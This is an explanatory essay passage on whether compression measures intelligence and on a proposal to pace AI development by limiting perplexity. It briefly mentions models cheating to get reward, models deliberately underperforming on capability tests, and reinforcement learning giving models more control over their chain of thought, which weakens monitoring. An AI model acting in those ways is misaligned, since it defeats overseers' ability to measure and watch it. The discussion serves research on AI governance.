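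Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, reduced this risk by using text that was new at the time. They collected about 100 million characters each of web pages, code and mathematics papers, and measured how well 31 language models compressed this text. They compared the results with the models' scores on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, coding and mathematics.

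They measured compression in bits per character, because models split text into tokens of different lengths. *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (2025) expresses this measure as the loss per token times the number of tokens per character. Suppose one model has a loss of 3 bits per token and averages four characters per token, while another has a loss of 2.5 bits and averages three. The second model has the lower perplexity but compresses worse, at 0.83 bits per character compared with 0.75 for the first.

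The correlation between bits per character and average benchmark score was −0.93 (negative because fewer bits go with higher scores). A straight line predicted the average score with a typical error of about 3 percentage points. The relationship held across developers and architectures, which makes it stronger evidence than a comparison of checkpoints from one model.

The correlation depends on the choice of text. It was much weaker when Huang and colleagues compared mathematics scores with compression of web pages, or general knowledge with compression of code. They left the Qwen models out of the mathematics fit because those models gave suspiciously high probabilities to the benchmark questions and had probably trained on some of them. Excluding them was reasonable, but their scores, which were above the fitted line, illustrate how training can raise a score without a matching improvement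 in compression.

More computation and better data would improve both prediction and benchmark scores, so the correlation doesn't show that one causes the other. Huang and colleagues also measured it only in base models, which have been pretrained but not yet trained to be assistants. They excluded fine-tuned models because those models no longer predict arbitrary text.

The models in this study date from 2023 and early 2024, and developers now rely much more on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers or completed tasks. This training does not directly optimize the loss on ordinary text. A model can also score higher by reasoning for longer before it answers, which leaves its weights, and therefore its bits per character, unchanged. The 2024 line is good evidence about base models of its time, but extending it to current agents would be risky. That risk matters for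 proposals to limit AI by its perplexity.

### Chollet's objection

Even a perfect correlation would not make compression and intelligence the same thing. François Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that skill itself is a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can buy as much of it as they like with built-in knowledge or training data. Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Schematically, each task contributes

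skill × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)

Priors are the relevant information a system starts with, and experience is the relevant new information it receives. Suppose two systems each start with a fifth of the information a task requires and reach the same skill. One learns the remaining four fifths the first time it appears, so its priors and experience add up to 1. The other learns more slowly and has to receive 1.8 times the information the task requires, so its total is 2. On this task, the fast learner is twice as intelligent.

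Chollet's objection to compression concerns generalization difficulty, the share of a good solution that the shortest solution to the training examples doesn't supply. If a good solution takes 1,000 bits and the shortest training solution supplies all but 400 of them, the difficulty is 0.4. Chollet argues that preparing for an uncertain future conflicts with compressing the behaviour that worked in the past.

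Suppose a system learns that the point −0.75 is false and 0.15 is true. "Greater than zero" is a short rule that fits both. If −0.1 then turns out to be true, the short rule fails. A longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one labels −0.1 correctly, because −0.1 is closer to 0.15 than to −0.75.

The example counts against keeping only the shortest rule for past behaviour, but not against ideal prediction. If −0.1 had been false, the short rule would have been right and the longer program wrong. Solomonoff's predictor keeps every program that fits the data, including the longer one, and shifts weight to the remaining programs when a short one fails.

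Nobody can calculate Chollet's formula exactly, because it defines difficulty, priors and experience through Kolmogorov complexity. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that acquiring skills efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that intelligence is nothing more than that. This criticism seems right, and it applies equally to compression.

### Solving puzzles by compression

Chollet also designed a benchmark, ARC-AGI, which has no connection with the Alignment Research Center. Each puzzle has a few pairs of coloured grids that follow a hidden rule, such as "move every object one cell to the right". The solver gets two guesses at applying the rule to a new grid. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that such a benchmark may measure aptitude for one kind of puzzle instead of general intelligence.

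Liao and Gu (2025), in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, solved some of these puzzles by minimizing description length. Their system, CompressARC, has 76,000 parameters and no pretraining. For each puzzle, it starts with random weights and trains a network to turn a random input into the complete set of grids. It minimizes the sum of two code lengths:

- the bits needed to specify the input
- the bits needed to correct the network's errors on the known grids

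The missing grid doesn't count toward the description length, so the network can fill it in with anything. The hope is that the shortest description of the known grids will also produce the right answer.

In one puzzle, lines divide the grid into boxes, and the colour of each outer box depends on its direction from the centre. After 50 training steps, CompressARC had reproduced the dividing lines. By step 350, it had the right colours in the right outer boxes. When Liao and Gu examined the compressed input, they found the positions of the lines and a table matching directions to colours, and nearly everything else had fallen to zero bits.

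CompressARC solved 20% of the 400 public evaluation puzzles, taking about 20 minutes on each. A standard image network, also trained only on the puzzle it was solving, solved 0.75%. Both scores are far below those of large language models, one of which had reached 87.5% on a similar set in 2024. But CompressARC learned from almost no data, so it is a counterexample to the view that compressing a few examples can't produce rules that work on new ones.

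CompressARC is weaker evidence that compression alone is enough. Liao and Gu designed the network's layers by hand for these puzzles, with built-in operations for directions, colours and shifts, and they attribute its abilities to particular layers. The network can't count, rotate shapes or plan. A brute-force search over rules, with no neural network, scored 40% on a different set of ARC-AGI puzzles. In Chollet's terms, CompressARC has very little experience but extensive priors.

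The description length is also incomplete because it leaves out the network's weights. They would take about 1.2 million bits at 16 bits each. Eight grids of 30 by 30 cells in ten colours take at most about 24,000 bits, so the weights could hold the whole puzzle many times over. Liao and Gu call the omission "somewhat reckless" and suggest that counting the weights might improve the results.

Compressing well can also be a narrow skill. *The KoLMogorov Test* (2025) tests language models on writing the shortest program that prints a given sequence. Models trained for the study compressed sequences from random synthetic programs better than earlier methods, but the gains carried over poorly to real data such as audio, text and DNA.

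*Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) explains why this can happen. Shorthand and a theory of planetary motion can both shorten an astronomer's notes, but only the theory helps predict where Venus will be. The paper calls compression "promiscuous" because very different kinds of structure can shorten the same data. This is a good reason to reject the claim that intelligence simply is compression, since we can't tell from the length of a description what someone who has it can do.

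### Structure and randomness

Finzi and colleagues try to measure the structure separately in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*. They consider all programs that can predict the data X within a time limit T, and choose the program P that minimizes

length of P + average of log₂ 1/P(X)

This is MDL's two-part code with a time limit. The length of the best program P is the epiplexity, which measures the structure an observer with limited computation can learn. The other term for that program is the time-bounded entropy, which measures what still looks random to that observer.

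Suppose a secure pseudorandom generator stretches a 128-bit seed into 1 million bits. The Shannon entropy of the output is 128 bits, and its Kolmogorov complexity is at most slightly higher, because a short program can reproduce it from the seed. But Finzi and colleagues prove that, for an observer with limited computation, the output's time-bounded entropy is close to the full million bits and its epiplexity is close to a small constant. If a fast program could predict the output noticeably better than chance, it could also distinguish the output from coin tosses, and the generator would not be secure.

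The epiplexity of real coin tosses and of a simple repeating pattern is low, because the best program for each is very short. This fits the intuition that there is almost nothing to learn from such data.

Other short programs produce data with much more structure. A cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that all update according to their neighbours. There are 256 rules of the simplest kind, so 8 bits specify any of them. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict the result of 48 updates. The models quickly learned to predict rule 15 perfectly but made no progress on rule 30. On rule 54, the loss fell slowly throughout training, which indicates high epiplexity. The three rules are equally short, but they differ in what a limited observer can learn from their results.

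A rough way to estimate epiplexity is to add up how far the loss was above its final value during training, which gives the regret of the prequential code. This estimate is usually several times higher than a more rigorous one, though both tend to rank datasets similarly.

An experiment with chess records shows that a model can compress its data less well than another and still learn more that is useful for a later task. Finzi and colleagues trained one model on games written as the moves followed by the final board, and another on the same games with the final board first. Under Shannon's theory, both versions contain the same total information. Working out the moves from the final board is harder, and the second model had a higher loss, meaning worse compression. But its epiplexity was also higher, and after further training it was much better at judging which side was ahead. The two models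 were equally good at chess puzzles.

The model that compressed its training data less well had therefore learned more that helped with one of the new tasks. Finzi and colleagues stress that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee this, because the structure a model learns may be irrelevant to the task.

Epiplexity is also unsuitable as an intelligence score. In another experiment with rule 54, models with limited computation had to learn a growing collection of patterns and how they collide. Above a certain amount of computation, a model that computed the updates one at a time became the better choice, probably because it had learned the simple rule itself. The estimated epiplexity then fell abruptly, even though the predictions had improved.

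## Perplexity as a limit on AI capability

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on AI companies to slow down together. To do that, they need a way to measure how fast they are moving. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using perplexity. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December that perplexity works well as a research tool but has serious drawbacks as a limit. Both published the losses of their companies' models, which AI companies rarely do.

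### OpenAI's proposal

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most techniques in modern AI harness intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a compressor (or predictor) on a very large body of data. If so, a model's loss on text it has never seen measures the source of its other abilities. For example, working out what an unfamiliar program is for helps a model predict the program's next line. The correlation between compression and benchmark scores in earlier base models fits this view.

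OpenAI measured its models on a held-out sample of its internal code. The log-perplexities and abilities below come from KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), a German report on the essay.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Abilities Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 | Useful chains of thought |
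| Current models | below 0.8 | below 2.23 | Large advances in computer security and mathematics |
| A newer model | about 0.76 | 2.14 | Solutions to open mathematical problems |

The perplexity column assumes natural logarithms, as Raschka (2026) does in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* when explaining OpenAI's chart. In base 2, the top and bottom figures would mean perplexities of 1.99 and 1.69.

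Small differences in loss add up over many tokens. When the loss falls from 0.99 to 0.76 nats per token, the geometric mean probability of the correct token rises from 37% to 47%. Over 1,000 tokens of code, the difference is 230 nats, so the better model gives the same code a probability about 10^100 times as high.

Pachocki wants all developers to adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. No company would go past a limit until it had reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring its models, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. The next limit would then apply. Pachocki considers this urgent because, when OpenAI switched to the model at 0.76, solutions to long-open problems appeared one after another in a single Slack thread. KIberblick reports that Pachocki thinks something similar could happen to AI research as early as 2027, and doubts that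 alignment and monitoring would advance as quickly.

Pachocki expects more abilities that change the field to appear at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70, a perplexity of about 2, but he doesn't know what they will be and suspects that nobody is testing for them. This seems the best argument for the proposal, because a benchmark can trigger a pause only over an ability that someone thought to test, whereas a limit on loss would also hold back unforeseen abilities, provided they depend on better prediction. Not knowing which abilities will appear also makes it hard to choose the limit. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a blog post that collects reactions, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

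There may also be little time to choose the limit. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. Getting from 0.76 to 0.69 would take more than three years at the old rate and a little over five months at the new one. Toby Ord worries that the change in slope is an artefact of measurement. Zvi Mowshowitz, on his blog Don't Worry About the Vase, doubts that it is, but notes that OpenAI admits its held-out sample is small.

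The essay concedes four weaknesses:

- Each company measures loss on its own data.
- The number doesn't reveal which tasks a model can do.
- Chain-of-thought reasoning makes models much more capable without lowering their perplexity.
- Nobody knows how low the loss can go.

### Anthropic's reply

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, grants that loss isolates how well a pretrained model compresses text, before reinforcement learning teaches it to solve science problems or write code. Kaplan also grants that developers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He shares Pachocki's broader aim of keeping AI from repeatedly improving itself without human oversight, and offers to work with OpenAI on common measures.

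Kaplan's objections are to loss as the basis for a limit. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese report on the reply, gives three:

1. Loss misses the gains from reinforcement learning.
2. Developers can change the number through the way they set up training or format the test.
3. A limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous than the pretraining it replaced.

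The third objection is the most serious, because it means a limit could do harm even if every company obeyed it. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to cheat to get its reward, as it did in the coding experiment by Anwar, Bakker and colleagues.

The first objection has figures behind it. oaoage lists these losses and capability scores from Kaplan's article.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
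|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly equal for all three Sonnets | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | nearly equal for all three Sonnets | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | nearly equal for all three Sonnets | 140 |

The score is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI created to combine many benchmarks into one scale. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that the index uses item response theory, which places model ability and benchmark difficulty on the same scale. The index can therefore score models tested on different sets of benchmarks.

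OpenAI trained o1 and o3 to reason at length before they answer. GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, presumably because they share a base model, yet o1 scores 15.5 points higher. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. A ban on models with a loss below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3.

These figures are compatible with Pachocki's view of where capability comes from. GPT-4.5 scores 10 points higher than GPT-4o, and neither was a reasoning model, so lower loss did go with higher capability when the models' later training was more similar. Loss may indicate how capable a model could become with further training. But a safety limit also has to work for the models that companies release, and the table is evidence that a limit on loss would not.

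Capability also accelerated over a longer period in which OpenAI's loss was almost flat. According to Don't Worry About the Vase, the loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index began growing nearly twice as fast in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared.

### Progress at a fixed loss

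How much would a limit slow things down? In November 2026, Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated this from 19 open-weight reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026 and ranging from 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. The regression has the form

capability score = a + b × (log-perplexity of the base model) + c × (release date)

The coefficient c, the yearly gain at a fixed perplexity, was 6.9 points (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight scores rose by 13.3 points a year over the reasoning era, so progress at a fixed perplexity was 52% as fast (interval 35% to 75%). The regression accounted for 90% of the variance in scores.

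If this carried over to the leading companies, a limit on perplexity would cut the pace of progress roughly in half. Ivanov calls that "far from given", and is especially unsure about a world in which a limit leaves post-training and longer reasoning as the only ways to improve. That doubt seems right, because no company in the sample was under a limit. A company under one would move staff and computing power into post-training, which could push the yearly gain well above 6.9 points. Ivanov describes a halving as the most a limit could achieve, but a long-lasting limit would slow progress by more than half if the gains from post-training on any one base model eventually run out.

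The release date is also a proxy for everything besides the base model's loss that changed over those 18 months. For example, if developers trained more on tasks that resemble the benchmarks, c would rise without a matching rise in general ability.

Epoch's trend for the best models of any kind is 16.6 points a year. If Anthropic's version of the index uses similar units, the 15.5-point gap between GPT-4o and o1 equals nearly a year of progress.

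### Why companies' scores are not comparable

Log-perplexity is an average per token, and companies split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models give the same 4,000-character file the same probability, e^−800. If one model's tokenizer splits the file into 1,000 tokens and the other's splits it into 800, their log-perplexities are 0.80 and 1.00. Both models compress the file equally well, but the difference in log-perplexity is about as large as the one between GPT-3.5 and the models of late 2026. Even using 5% fewer tokens would raise a log-perplexity of 0.76 to 0.80.

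O'Shei (2026) makes this objection to the proposal in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*. The same problem can also affect one company's series of models. OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase mentions a concern that the published curve may not correct for the change.

Measuring loss per character, as Huang and colleagues did, solves the tokenizer problem, and Ivanov also corrects for tokenizers. Neither method makes results from different private test sets comparable. Repetitive code is easier to predict than code full of arbitrary names, so 0.76 on OpenAI's files could correspond to almost any number on Anthropic's. A model may also do well on a company's code because it trained on similar code from the same company.

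According to oaoage, only the slopes of the two companies' curves are comparable, not the levels. Even the slopes are only roughly comparable. In the example above, the model with longer tokens would show a 25% steeper slope for the same improvement in compression, and a test set with more predictable text could change the slope again.

Ord also objected that OpenAI tested on code after training its recent models with more emphasis on code. Ivanov measured perplexity separately on web text, code and a miscellaneous mixture, all written after the models' training data ended. The three measures correlated strongly, and the choice of text made little difference to the result. A shared test set might therefore rank models fairly whichever kind of text it used. But a public test set could leak into training data, so an outside evaluator would probably have to keep it secret and replace it regularly.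 The evaluator would probably also need access to every company's token probabilities.

### The unknown floor

The loss can't fall below the entropy of the text, but nobody knows what that entropy is. The table shows the share of the avoidable loss (the part above the entropy) that three equal improvements would remove, under two guesses about the entropy.

| Fall in loss | Floor at 0.30 | Floor at 0.65 |
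|---|---|---|
| 0.99 to 0.91 | 12% | 24% |
| 0.84 to 0.76 | 15% | 42% |
| 0.76 to 0.68 | 17% | 73% |

If the floor is low, the three steps are of similar size. If it is at 0.65, the last step removes nearly three quarters of what the model still gets wrong about the text. If it is at 0.72, no model could reach Pachocki's window of 0.68 to 0.70. Evenly spaced limits could therefore allow much bigger jumps near the end, when caution would matter most.

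Even if we knew the floor on the loss, we couldn't tell from it which abilities a model has yet to learn. Suppose a new skill lowers the loss on one token in 10,000 by 5 nats. The average loss then falls by 0.0005 nats, too little to notice on OpenAI's chart, however important the skill is.

Models can also rank differently by average loss than by success rate. In a test with two options for each token, suppose one model always gives the correct option a probability of 60%. Its top choice is always right, and its average loss is 0.51. Another model gives the correct option 99% on nine tokens out of ten and 20% on the tenth. Its top choice is wrong a tenth of the time, but its average loss is only 0.17.

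### From forecast to limit

A forecast based on loss needs only a stable relationship between loss and capability, but it can still be badly wrong. *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* (Liu, 2024) explains a method, due to Barnett and Besiroglu, that treats KL divergence as the average evidence each token gives a judge who is trying to tell a model's writing from a human's. At 0.01 nats per token, the judge needs about 460 tokens on average to reach odds of 100 to 1. As the loss falls, the model can go undetected for longer. Liu calculated that a scaled-up GPT able to write human-like science papers would cost about 200 years of global GDP. Less than three years later, OpenAI's models were solving long-open mathematical problems. A correct proof doesn't have to pass for human writing, so a threshold based on imitation can be far too high.

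Enforcing a limit would also give companies a reason to keep their reported loss high. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to every token containing a Z. Because −ln 0 is infinite, a single Z in the test text makes the average loss and the perplexity infinite, yet the model can be arbitrarily capable at everything that doesn't need the letter.

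A less extreme version would look more believable. If 1% of tokens contain a Z and the model gives each of them a probability of one in a trillion, those tokens add about 0.28 nats to its average loss. That would raise a loss of 0.76 to about 1.03, which is worse than GPT-3.5's.

A developer can also raise a model's loss without reducing its capability, by adding a dummy token that never occurs in real text, giving it a probability of one half at every step, and halving the probability of every other token. The loss rises by exactly ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, and the perplexity doubles. Anyone who ignores the dummy token when sampling recovers the original model.

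An inspector with access to the model's probabilities would easily catch these tricks, but choices about training are harder to police. For instance, a company could end what it calls pretraining early and move the rest of the text into a later stage. The official base model would then have a high loss, even though the finished model would have learned from the same data. A workable rule would have to define which version of a model counts, and someone outside the company would have to check compliance.

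The link between loss and monitoring gives some support to both sides. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), an OpenAI study that Pachocki co-wrote, found that lower base-model perplexity improves a model's reasoning when it writes no chain of thought. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, gives more evidence for this relationship and asks all the leading companies to publish it for their own models. A model that can do more without writing its reasoning down gives a monitor less to read, which is a good reason to tie a limit on loss to progress in monitoring. But the OpenAI study also found that reinforcement learning can increase a model's control over what its chain of thought contains. If a limit on loss led companies to use more reinforcement learning, as Kaplan fears, the extra training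 might undo the limit's benefit to monitoring.

### Other measures

Kaplan wants companies to track several things at once. oaoage lists overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much AI research AI systems perform, how well people oversee AI agents, and how each company divides its computing power. O'Shei would test agents in isolated environments to see which tasks they complete and whether they stay within their permissions.

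These measures are closer to the dangers a limit is meant to prevent, but they also have weaknesses. Benchmarks become less useful over time, as Pachocki points out, and a model can lower its capability score by deliberately doing badly on a test. A limit on computing power alone would miss improvements in efficiency, which is why one METR employee, quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, considers perplexity a better measure than computing power.

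Pachocki's limits would also draw on other measurements, so the two companies disagree less than the exchange might suggest. One way to combine their approaches is to set separate limits on loss and capability, and have companies stop at whichever they reach first. With a capability limit of 145 alongside the loss limit of 0.89, both GPT-4.5 and o3 would have triggered a pause.
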